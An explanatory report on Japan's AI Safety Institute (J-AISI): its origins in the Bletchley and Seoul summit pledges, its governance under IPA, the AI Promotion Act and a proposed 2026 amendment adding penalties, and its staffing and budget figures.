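# Japan's AI Safety Institute: mandate, staff and budget measured against Japan's international pledges

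## What Japan promised and the institute it set up

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a government body that studies how to evaluate the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and writes guidance for the organisations that build and use them. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Britain had announced the first such institute three months earlier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Japan joined other governments in backing the creation or expansion of these institutes. By July 2026, J-AISI (2026) counted ten members, including the European Union, in an international network of institutes and similar bodies. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates Japan's AI policy across the ministries, says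 that the institute had overwhelmingly fewer people and less money than its British and American counterparts.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Japan's institute followed Britain's example. On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would turn its temporary task force on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, into a permanent institute. The United States set up its own institute inside its standards agency, NIST. On 21 December 2023 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, that Japan would do the same. According to the minutes, published as the Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), Kishida said that Britain and the United States had created bodies for AI safety research, and that Japan needed one that could work with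 them, study evaluation methods and draw up standards. He wanted it open by about January 2024.

The government missed that date by two weeks. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) announced the opening on 14 February. The deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, said in a lecture that July that serious work began only in April (Hiramoto (2024), in *AI 規制について*). J-AISI was three months old when leaders met for the Seoul summit on 21 May. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan reported that Kishida, in a message to the summit, presented the institute as a step Japan had already taken and said that it would work with foreign partners towards interoperable evaluation methods.

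Japan had already created its institute when it made the Seoul pledge to "create or expand" institutes, so the pledge did not lead to the institute's creation. Japan's remaining commitments under the pledge were to expand the institute and cooperate with others.

### What the Seoul documents commit Japan to

The summit produced three texts, including the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published. It was agreed by the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and by the European Union. In the fourth paragraph, they "support existing and ongoing efforts" to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". They also "strive to promote" joint work on safety research and want the institutions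 to learn from one another through networks.

The same eleven parties agreed a more detailed annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, the leaders "commend the collective work" of creating or expanding public institutions that facilitate "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The "and/or" matters for Japan because an institute that only writes guidance fits the description as well as one that tests models. The leaders came closest to promising resources in a list of steps that "may include" the "mutual strengthening of research, testing, and guidance capacities". The other steps are exchanging information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, building evaluations and datasets jointly, and setting up shared technical resources. The leaders also declared a "shared ambition to develop an international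 network".

A day later, ministers from 27 countries, including Japan, and an EU representative agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024, in "The World and Japan" Database). Through their institutes, the ministers "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models, but only of models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. Under that wording, each government is responsible for models developed in its own country, so Japan's institute would not fall short of the statement by never testing a leading American model before its release.

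These pledges are political, and loose enough that a government could keep them while spending little. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), called the three texts "outcome documents", and they contain no ratification procedure, no penalty and no body to check compliance. The leaders wrote that they intend to "report progress", but did not settle to whom or when. The ministers tied two pieces of work to the next summit, in France. They looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety before the summit, and hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk. None of the three texts gives a budget or headcount for any institute. The ministers' single reference to "financial investment" is about AI innovation, and before making any commitment they acknowledged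 their "different domestic capacities".

### Tasks and structure

The founding plan dates from the same month as the launch. In the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), written with IPA, officials gave J-AISI three provisional tasks:

- to study standards, tools and criteria for safety evaluation, including countermeasures against disinformation, the overlap of AI with cybersecurity, and possible test environments;
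- to study methods for carrying out safety evaluations;
- to work with foreign institutes, the British and American ones above all.

The list of tasks does not include testing models. The same paper has a page on the British institute, which it describes as developing evaluation methods and also carrying out evaluations, independently of commercial pressure. Whoever drafted the Japanese tasks knew of that option and chose a narrower one, at least to begin with. Five months later, Hiramoto said that J-AISI is not a regulator and that its job is to give technical support to the Cabinet Office and other parts of government that consider regulation.

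Ten ministries and agencies took part at the start, including the Cabinet Office, METI, the Digital Agency, the National Police Agency and the defence and foreign ministries. The health, agriculture and land ministries joined later. J-AISI now counts twelve, treating two offices of the Cabinet Secretariat as one. It also has four partner institutes, all public research bodies: NICT for communications, RIKEN for general science, NII for informatics and AIST for industrial technology.

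Two committees connect all these to the institute. The upper one is a liaison conference that discusses important matters, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. Planners expected it to meet two or three times a year. According to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024), the first meeting, on 29 February 2024, brought together bureau chiefs and officials of similar rank with senior figures from the research bodies. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy and later prime minister, asked them to contribute both people and knowledge to J-AISI. The lower one is a steering committee under J-AISI's director, made up of section-chief-level officials and the partner institutes. Under the plan, it meets monthly and manages projects.

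A secretariat inside IPA does the daily work. It began with five teams, for planning, technology, evaluation frameworks, standards and security. By July 2026 J-AISI had regrouped them into three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security.

J-AISI wrote in its report on 2024 that the Cabinet Office and the ministries give it policy and it then does the studies, whereas in Britain one department makes both the policy and the technical decisions. A footnote in the founding plan also requires J-AISI to consult the ministries before it deals with foreign institutes and to report back promptly. This keeps Japan's positions consistent but leaves the institute little room to make commitments abroad on its own, although international cooperation is the clearest request in the Seoul documents.

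### IPA as host

The clearest argument for putting J-AISI in IPA is speed. The institute opened eight weeks after Kishida announced it, which would have been very hard to manage with a new public body. METI said at the launch that the institute could also draw on the knowledge and the domestic and foreign networks that the ministry had built up through IPA and AIST. IPA already worked on cybersecurity and digital infrastructure, and the American government had made a comparable choice with NIST.

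The arrangement made a fast start possible, but the arguments against it are mostly about who is in charge. The Cabinet Office leads on AI policy but does not formally supervise IPA, the agency that carries it out. IPA answers to METI and, since April 2025, to the Digital Agency as well. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to make the Cabinet Office a co-supervisor of J-AISI's work, with steady funding from both the Cabinet Office and METI. It also wanted J-AISI to have the authority to hire experts itself, at salaries above civil-service levels. In its April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office said it would study the supervision and funding proposals and noted that co-supervision would require a change in the law.

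IPA, which hosts J-AISI, has taken on several new roles since 2024. Matano (2026), an executive officer at the agency, listed them in *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*: J-AISI's secretariat, a digital infrastructure role shared with the Digital Agency, new cybersecurity duties and, from August 2025, investment and debt guarantees for semiconductors and AI. Matano warned that an agency growing this way ends up with silos, scattered staff and budgets, and unclear priorities unless it deliberately connects the parts. The warning was part of a case for management reform and did not single out J-AISI. The investment role raises another concern, because the Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a neutral third party, but its host now helps finance the industry whose products J-AISI studies. Nothing in Matano's account suggests that the investment role has influenced J-AISI's work.

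It is hard to tell how much the choice of IPA has held the institute back. The Cabinet Office attributed J-AISI's weaknesses to a shortage of people and money, but one weakness on its list looks structural. Officials wrote that J-AISI had failed to become a command post for the national research institutes and only used what its partners produced. As a unit inside one agency, J-AISI has no authority over RIKEN or NICT, and a bigger budget alone would not give it any.

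### Akiko Murakami

J-AISI's first director, Akiko Murakami, is a computer scientist who now works as an insurance executive. She joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in Tokyo in 1999 and, according to Stanford HAI's *Akiko Murakami*, spent 16 years there working on natural language processing and text mining, then five as an architect on IBM's Watson software. In 2015 she founded, as a volunteer, a group that applies information technology to disaster relief. She moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021 and was its chief digital officer when the government appointed her in February 2024.

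Murakami kept her insurance job, telling the ministries at the first liaison conference that she would direct J-AISI as a concurrent post. In April 2025 she took on a larger role as group chief data officer of the parent company, SOMPO Holdings, according to the career summary in Murakami (2025), *生成AIの社会的影響について*. She has also sat on several government panels, including a study group on AI regulation that met before the AI Promotion Act of 2025. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) lists her as the group's deputy chair.

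Murakami defends holding both posts by pointing to her experience as a researcher, developer and corporate user of AI, and to her contacts in all three fields. That is a fair point for an institute whose guidance is meant for companies. But the government calls the institute neutral, and its head is a serving executive of a large company that uses AI. She also cannot do either job full time. J-AISI's overview of 1 July 2026 still lists her as executive director and her SOMPO post as current.

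Murakami has always included support for industry in her public account of the institute's purpose. In February 2024 she told the ministries that J-AISI should learn from the countries that were ahead, help Japan's AI industry compete globally, and let people in Japan use the most advanced technology with confidence. By May 2026 her slides, *AISIの活動紹介* (Murakami, 2026), gave the aim as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The three roles listed under that aim are spreading trustworthy AI products, using international standards to make Japanese industry more competitive, and preventing AI incidents that endanger lives, property or national security. The wording follows the Cabinet Office's plan from the month before almost exactly, so it is government policy at least as much as a personal conviction. It is also quite different from the Seoul texts,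 in which the leaders wrote mainly about the science of safety.

### Three yardsticks

Whether Japan has given J-AISI enough depends on the standard, and there are three candidates.

Of the standards the institute can be measured against, only the Seoul pledges are commitments to other governments. Readers can use them to check whether the institute has grown since May 2024 and whether it shares methods and data with its counterparts, but the pledges don't specify how much growth would be enough. Ten more staff and one joint exercise a year would arguably satisfy every sentence, and Japan would clearly fail only if it shrank the institute or pulled out of the network.

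The pledges contain no numbers, but the Japanese government's own targets do. In December 2025 the ruling party's committee asked for 60 staff, and Takaichi, by then prime minister, asked for 200. The Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026 set targets of 60 within a year and 100 within three. Comparing the institute with these targets shows whether the government did what it had called necessary. The targets are poor evidence of what the work requires, because Takaichi based the figure of 200 on the size of the British institute. They also came more than a year and a half after the Seoul summit, so missing them would be a domestic failure rather than a broken international promise.

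Comparable institutes abroad show how other signatories interpreted the same loosely worded pledges, but headcounts alone can mislead. The Cabinet Office complained about Japan's small staff alongside a table that lists about 30 people at the American institute, as of 2024, and 31 at Japan's. Mandates also differ. The EU's AI Office, which J-AISI (2025) treats as an equivalent body, has responsibilities under the EU's AI Act, and the British institute tests frontier models, which was not among the Japanese institute's founding tasks. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more weight on national security and competitiveness. Britain is still the most useful comparison, and a fairer one from December 2025 onwards, when Takaichi made the British institute the benchmark for Japan's.

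## What the AI Promotion Act lets the institute do

The AI Promotion Act gives J-AISI no powers. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act in May 2025, fifteen months after the institute opened, but none of the 28 articles or the supplementary provisions mentions a safety institute. J-AISI gets its tasks from cabinet plans and the ministries it serves, and it needs a company's consent to see anything the company has not released. In November 2026 a government working group proposed a larger role for J-AISI and binding duties for providers of the most capable AI.

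### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act grew out of an interim report that two advisory bodies published in February 2025. The official summary, *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025), recommends a stronger central body for AI policy, a national strategy, government investigations followed by guidance to companies, and state guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 framework that Japan launched in 2023. The Act includes all four. The Cabinet Office explains on its web page about the Act that Japan legislated because it was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were anxious about the risks.

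Most of the Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) sets out tasks for the national government. Saito, Namba and Sano (2026), in *日本の AI 法制*, a commentary from the law firm network One Asia Lawyers, count only Article 7 as a rule of conduct for companies. Under Article 7, any business that develops, provides or uses AI in its work "is to endeavor" to make active use of AI, but "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The Act has no penalty for ignoring either duty. It also has no express clause on companies abroad, although the responsible minister told the lower house in April 2025 that it applies to foreign companies doing business with people or firms in Japan.

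Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines that follow international norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of cabinet ministers created by the Act, adopted them on 19 December 2025. Their recommendations to companies include management oversight throughout an AI system's life, reasonable openness about training data and safeguards against criminal misuse. Compliance is voluntary, as it is with J-AISI's own guides.

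Article 16 is the government's main instrument for dealing with companies. Under it, the government collects information on AI trends, analyses cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and works out countermeasures. Based on the results, it then gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". Saito and colleagues point out that the Japanese wording directs the government to act rather than merely allowing it to. They also cite press reports that officials were considering publishing the names of companies in some cases. But Article 16 contains no power to demand documents, enter premises or issue orders. Because its duties fall on the state, J-AISI takes part in an investigation only when the government brings it in.

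Article 18 requires the government to have a Basic Plan for AI, which the Headquarters drafts and the cabinet adopts. The plan carries weight inside government because the prime minister chairs the Headquarters and every other minister belongs to it. Article 25 also lets the Headquarters request materials, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and incorporated administrative agencies. IPA is one of these agencies, and this is the Act's closest link to J-AISI. For everyone else, including private companies, the Japanese text uses a softer verb, "ask" (依頼する) instead of "request" (求める), and the Headquarters may ask only when it finds the cooperation "particularly necessary".

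A review clause in the supplementary provisions requires the government to examine how the Act is working and to take further measures if it finds them necessary, but sets no deadline. Committees of both houses also attached resolutions to the bill. According to Saito and colleagues' summary, the committees asked the government not to impose excessive burdens or disclosure on companies during investigations, and to consider risk-based regulation if new risks emerge that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle. Such resolutions are political requests without legal force, so they could not give J-AISI any power even if they named it.

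### Tasks from the Basic Plans

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Four days earlier, Takaichi had given the Headquarters six instructions on how ministers should act on it. The second was the "drastic strengthening" of J-AISI, to leave nothing to chance in AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's April 2026 draft. Officials then made J-AISI's functions one of six themes for revising the plan, alongside investment targets, regulatory reform, training, human skills and data strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's discussion paper *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026).

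The second Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, is more specific. In the draft that went to ministers, *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), J-AISI's work includes "active evaluation of high-performance AI" to deter threats to national security. Under a separate item on cyber defence, J-AISI is to collect information on "the cybersecurity performance of AI models" and evaluate it. The institute is also to write guidelines for AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own), gather and share information on AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and help set international standards.

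This goes well beyond J-AISI's founding tasks. The July draft also calls for a mechanism for using J-AISI's results in rules, guidelines and the ministries' own practice. That could give the institute considerable influence, even without legal power, if the ministries act on its findings.

Between the two plans, the Cabinet Office had restated J-AISI's mission as four activities in its April draft:

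- making yardsticks for AI, meaning guidelines, benchmarks and technical input for a future certification scheme;
- acquiring the ability to evaluate AI itself, beginning with a test environment and moving on to whether frontier models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright;
- collecting, analysing and supplying information about AI, including incidents abroad that existing reporting channels miss;
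- leading international coordination, through the network of institutes and through technical help for emerging economies.

The third activity includes support for Article 16 investigations. Under the draft, J-AISI would supply technical knowledge about deepfakes, intellectual property infringement, and misinformation or bias that leads to unfair treatment in education and hiring. It would also work with developers to examine AI inside products, and pass on technical information that could help keep high-risk products off the market. The government would still decide what to do with that information.

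A plan of this kind commits the government and sets out what ministries are to organise and fund. The cabinet can rewrite it without the Diet's approval, and intends to do so every year for the time being. The plan cannot oblige private companies to act, because that would require a statutory power, which only the Diet can grant.

### If a developer refuses to share a model

Suppose a foreign developer is about to release a model with strong hacking abilities. The July plan made J-AISI responsible for evaluating such abilities, so it asks to test the model first, but the developer refuses.

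J-AISI would first look to any agreement it has with the company. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, on 29 October 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the main points are sharing information and good practice on evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where the technology is heading. They do not include access to unreleased models, though the April draft envisages misuse tests on new products from companies that have signed such memoranda. If there were no agreement, or it did not cover the request, J-AISI could only ask again.

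The government could then open an Article 16 investigation and bring J-AISI in as technical support. The developer would now have a duty to cooperate under Article 7, assuming the Act applies to it. The Act does not define cooperation, so it is debatable whether the developer would have to hand over a model. The Headquarters could add its own request under Article 25. If the developer still refused, the government could give it guidance and perhaps publish its name, but could not order it to comply, search its offices or fine it. J-AISI would have to wait for the model's release and test it as any other customer could.

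Without a statutory power, the institute could still test models before release if developers agreed. The same Cabinet Office paper lists agreements for such testing between the American institute and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers may agree because they want the institute's expertise or the government's goodwill, and a voluntary arrangement can work well as long as they want either. It is weakest with a company that has something to hide or sees little to gain from the Japanese government's approval.

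### Who supervises J-AISI

The AI Promotion Act put the Cabinet Office in charge of the Headquarters' secretariat and added AI policy to its statutory duties. But it left supervision of IPA, and therefore of J-AISI, with METI and the Digital Agency.

The ruling party's proposal to make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor would require a change in the law, not just a cabinet decision, because Japan fixes by statute which ministers supervise an incorporated administrative agency. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office aimed to study the idea by the end of spring. There was still no sign of an amendment in early December, and the working group's November list of legal changes includes J-AISI's role but not its supervision.

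In the meantime the government has used the Basic Plan as a substitute. The July draft names a lead body for each measure. The Cabinet Office leads on strengthening J-AISI, with support from METI and the communications ministry. The Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's coordinating office, leads on the package that includes evaluating models' cyber abilities. J-AISI thus takes its priorities from two offices that have no formal authority over its host, IPA. This probably works well enough while everyone agrees. If they disagreed over IPA's resources, METI and the Digital Agency would have the legal authority, and the Cabinet Office would have to persuade them.

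### The amendment outlined in November 2026

The July draft called for "more agile" use of Article 16 and for constant review of the Act itself. A Cabinet Office working group on the legal framework held its first meeting for that review on 28 October 2026. Its seven members include law professors, practising lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report based on the group's papers, reports that one member said voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places but not in others. Another objected that the article presupposes harm that has already happened, and asked whether the state could demand reports when harm was only feared. That objection fits the part of Article 16 about analysing cases. The article also covers gathering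 information, which does not require prior harm but does not oblige a company to answer.

The group's outline of 18 November contains the most direct evidence that the present law is too weak. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), the government had carried out Article 16 investigations, and some companies did not cooperate. The outline does not identify the companies or the investigations, so the refusals may have had nothing to do with frontier models. Still, they show that companies can ignore the duty in Article 7 and that the government has no effective response.

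A first draft on 11 November had four elements: a duty on certain AI companies to take safety measures, reports to the state, recommendations from the state, and orders backed by penalties. The outline a week later split the reports into those a company must make after serious harm and those the state can demand. It also added a fifth element, the expansion of J-AISI's role, and described J-AISI as a body that evaluates the safety of AI models. It left open how far the role should grow.

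The working group wanted to keep the regulation narrow. It considered general rules on AI development and use inappropriate, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI. The new duties would apply only to providers whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing severe harm through cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or unexpected behaviour of the AI. The service would also have to be in use in Japan "to a certain extent", and foreign providers that meet that test would "naturally" be covered. Companies that only build a regulated model into their own products would mostly be exempt from these duties.

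The outline proposes "indirect" penalties. A provider that neglects safety measures would risk punishment only if it then defied the state, for example by refusing to submit a report or disobeying an order. The advantage is that companies would know when they risk punishment, and officials would not need to prove in court what adequate safety meant for a new technology. The drawback is that the state might step in only after the damage is done. At the first meeting, members had also raised emergency orders and direct penalties for cases that affect public safety, but the milder option went into the outline.

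The outline does not set a threshold for which AI it would cover. Papers for the working group compared two foreign approaches, both based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes a systemic risk from 10<sup>25</sup> operations upwards, and laws in California and other American states start at 10<sup>26</sup>. One member expected the computation needed for a given ability to fall, and wanted a test based on measured capabilities as well. If Japan took that advice, a public body would have to measure those capabilities, and J-AISI is the obvious candidate. The choice of threshold may therefore matter as much to J-AISI as the item in the outline that names it.

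### What the companies asked for

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from abroad. 日本時事新聞 reported the positions of three of them.

Anthropic went furthest in accepting regulation. Its Japanese arm called developers' voluntary efforts "insufficient" and supported clear rules, with government oversight, for developers of the most advanced models only. It suggested binding requirements to report serious incidents and produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted several countries to accept a single evaluation and a single report, and Japan to count its Hiroshima Process reports towards any Japanese requirement. Mutual recognition would save companies work and could help a small institute that cannot repeat every test, but it could also leave J-AISI mostly reading other institutes' results.

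Google warned against "rigid approaches" and asked Japan not to impose duties that apply before a release. It wanted incident reporting to fit existing rules for cyber incidents and to be limited, for example, to events that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every company, whatever its size or home country and whether or not it publishes its model's weights (the learned numbers that let others run the model). The request about duties before release affects J-AISI most, because testing before a launch will stay voluntary if the government agrees to it.

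SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds Japanese-language models, was mainly concerned with fairness between domestic and foreign companies. It asked the government to limit reports to what their purpose requires and to protect trade secrets. It also said that rules that don't reach services run from abroad would put the burden on companies that take precautions in Japan. SB Intuitions has an interest in saying so because it competes with American developers, but members of the working group had made the same point at their first meeting. The outline does not explain how the government would make a company with no offices or servers in Japan obey an order, which is much harder than writing foreign providers into the law.

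### The bill and J-AISI's future role

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that the government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (ITHome, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo news agency report, also mentions compulsory safety measures, penalties and the reporting of serious accidents. The Act of 2025 remains unchanged until the Diet passes such a bill.

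*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives much more detail, but it is a secondary account, and Jiji's short report has none of its figures. According to Faisal, companies that disobey an order could face fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals up to a year in prison. Officials could inspect companies' premises and publish the names of those that ignore recommendations. J-AISI would assess an AI system's capabilities and whether its safeguards are adequate. The bill would go to the ordinary Diet session of 2027. The fine would be small compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the larger developers could easily afford it. Inspections and prison terms would be harder to ignore, at least for companies with staff in Japan.

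If J-AISI did get that role, the government could base a binding order on the institute's technical judgement. The developer in the earlier example could no longer ignore the authorities without risk, because they could demand a report, recommend safety measures, order the developer to adopt them and punish it for refusing. But none of the five elements in the November outline requires a company to hand over an unreleased model. Unless the bill adds that duty, or defines J-AISI's assessments to include it, the institute will still need the developer's permission to test a model before release.

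## Counting the staff and the money

J-AISI had about 30 people in March 2026, two years after it opened, and the government had promised to double that number. Its funding grew much faster than its staff, from 380 million yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 to 8.8 billion yen in the one for fiscal 2025, about 23 times as much. A supplementary budget is extra spending that the Diet approves partway through the fiscal year, which runs from April to March. This money does not recur automatically.

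*AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), J-AISI's annual report of 31 March, gives a headcount of about 30, including part-time staff. The Cabinet Office's draft plan of 7 April gives 31, including people in concurrent posts, as well as both supplementary budget figures. J-AISI's regular funding is harder to find. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a one-page summary of AI spending in the initial budget for fiscal 2026, has no line for the institute.

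| Date or budget | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | 380 million yen | J-AISI | Cabinet Office |
| Fiscal 2025 initial budget | 600 million yen | AI safety and security across ministries, with J-AISI as the central body | Cabinet Office |
| Fiscal 2026 budget request | 680 million yen | Security of AI agents, for J-AISI and partner bodies | Cabinet Office |
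| December 2025 | About 30 staff | The ruling party's starting point for its target | Cabinet Office |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | 8.8 billion yen | Strengthening J-AISI, including work by other bodies | Cabinet Office |
| Fiscal 2026 initial budget | 1.1 billion yen | All AI governance, with no line for J-AISI | Cabinet Office |
| March 2026 | About 30 staff | Full-time and part-time together | AISI Japan |
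| April 2026 | 31 staff | Including concurrent posts | Cabinet Office |

### Who the 31 are

Staff in concurrent posts also have a job elsewhere. The Cabinet Office notes that J-AISI shares some of its 31 people with IPA and RIKEN, and its director also works for an insurance group. Neither document gives the number of shared staff or their hours, so the full-time equivalent is unknown, but it is below 31. If ten of the 31 worked half their week at J-AISI, for example, it would have the working time of 26 full-time staff.

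In March J-AISI divided this staff among six teams, or about five people each. AISI Japan calls the institute a "virtual organisation" whose members work under different rules for handling information, and reports that its many layers of governance make it hard to react quickly. Sharing staff therefore slows the institute somewhat, as well as limiting the hours they can work for it. But it can also bring in a RIKEN researcher whom J-AISI could not have hired outright. The headcount also leaves out people at the partner institutes whose work J-AISI uses.

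### Targets of 60, 100 and 200

The government promised to double the institute's staff in its first Basic Plan. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported on 12 December that a draft called for an "immediate" expansion from roughly 30 people, and the cabinet kept that wording when it adopted the plan on 23 December. On 19 December, the ruling party's committee called for 60 people as a first step and told the government to use the British institute as its benchmark "in both quality and quantity". The same day, Prime Minister Takaichi asked for 200, "on a par with Britain". She told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, to gather people from every ministry, industry and universities.

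| Target | Who set it | Date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Ruling party committee | 19 December 2025 | As soon as possible |
| 200 | Prime Minister Takaichi | 19 December 2025 | None |
| About double (roughly 60) | First Basic Plan | 23 December 2025 | Immediately |
| 60 | Cabinet Office roadmap | 7 April 2026 | Fiscal 2026 |
| 100 | Cabinet Office roadmap | 7 April 2026 | Fiscal 2028 |

The roadmap is a chart with one column for the first year and another for the period up to the third year. It most naturally means 60 people by March 2027 and 100 by March 2029. The later figure is half of what Takaichi asked for, and the roadmap gives no date for reaching the full number. Britain's institute may also have grown by then, since the same Cabinet Office document gives its target as 300.

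None of these numbers is a count of staff actually employed. In April the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI was hiring engineers, mainly researchers, to grow from 30 staff to 60. In July a Cabinet Office lecture on AI policy still listed the doubling as planned. The lecture slide may only repeat the December plan, so it is weak evidence that hiring had stalled. J-AISI's overview from the same month gives no headcount, and there seems to be no later official count, so J-AISI could have had 35 people or 55 by December 2026.

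In its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, published in April 2026, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party again asked for a stronger J-AISI but gave no figure. It also called for at least twice as many staff at the secretariat of the AI Strategic Headquarters, a different body in the Cabinet Office. That number is easy to mistake for a J-AISI target.

### Thirteen officials on loan

Part of the increase is meant to come from ministries. The party wanted every ministry to send someone to J-AISI, and those that work on digital policy to send several. It argued that each ministry needs its own specialists in AI safety, so the loans would also serve as training. From the middle of February 2026 the government asked ministries for people, and by April it was negotiating over 13 posts:

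- five for safety guidelines in fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, along with data quality and a possible certification scheme;
- three for running the organisation, including accounts, contracts and personnel;
- three for AI security and national security;
- one for work with foreign institutes;
- one for surveys of how people use AI, including improper uses.

Even if all 13 arrived and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people, 16 short of 60. The Cabinet Office was looking for officials at roughly the level of section chief or deputy director, to start between April and July 2026 and stay for one or two years. The last of them would return to their ministries in the summer of 2028, before the deadline for 100 staff. The ministries would then have to send replacements to keep the number steady.

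Ministry officials can negotiate with other departments, manage contracts and write guidance for industries they know. But few of the jobs on the list, apart from perhaps the three security posts, involve testing a model. Most of the people who can do that have to be recruited.

### The problem of pay

AISI Japan reports that AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and that limits on public-sector pay make it harder to attract them. The Liberal Democratic Party had already asked for salaries above civil-service levels. In response, the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）* assigned METI and IPA to adjust pay scales and internal rules so that the institute could offer high, flexible annual salaries. The changes were planned for early 2026, but the Cabinet Office's April draft does not report that the new scales were in place.

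Higher pay would help, but Britain's experience suggests that pay is not all that matters. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than private companies. The Cabinet Office's notes list professors and former Google and OpenAI employees among the British staff. They also mention the institute's privileged access to leading models and priority access to computing power, which are likely reasons a researcher might accept a lower salary. J-AISI has had much less model access and computing power to offer, so a new pay scale might not be enough to attract the same kind of people.

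### Where the 8.8 billion yen goes

The Cabinet Office planned to transfer the money to METI on 30 January 2026, and METI would then pass it to IPA for J-AISI's work. Under METI's January 2026 plan for strengthening J-AISI, IPA would then commission private companies. The plan was for a government programme that turns research into practical uses, and it probably covers only part of the 8.8 billion yen, which the Cabinet Office describes as a total.

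The Cabinet Office lists four uses for that total:

- methods for checking the safety of AI output, mainly in Japanese, which J-AISI would offer to companies;
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents;
- research, guidelines and work on international standards for robots that work alongside people;
- a study of how to evaluate frontier models, agents and AI-controlled machines in advance, including steps towards a dedicated test environment.

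The money for robot research is counted as strengthening J-AISI, but J-AISI would not spend it on itself. In the earlier response to the party, officials had written that J-AISI would do this research "together with" AIST, a partner institute with its own staff and budget. In April they wrote that the work would be commissioned from AIST. A companion METI plan for safety trials in robotics also includes some strengthening of J-AISI's organisation, so spending on robotics and spending on J-AISI itself are mixed.

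METI's plan is more precise about what companies would do. They would survey the security of AI agents, build the testing tools and datasets, write the evaluation program and study certification schemes. J-AISI would produce the guides, gather information through the international network and oversee the contracts. By March 2027 METI expected one guide, one tool, three datasets and one evaluation program, plus a scheme for certifying AI systems. Neither METI's plan nor the Cabinet Office's list gives an amount for each item, so neither shows how much J-AISI would keep for its own staff and equipment.

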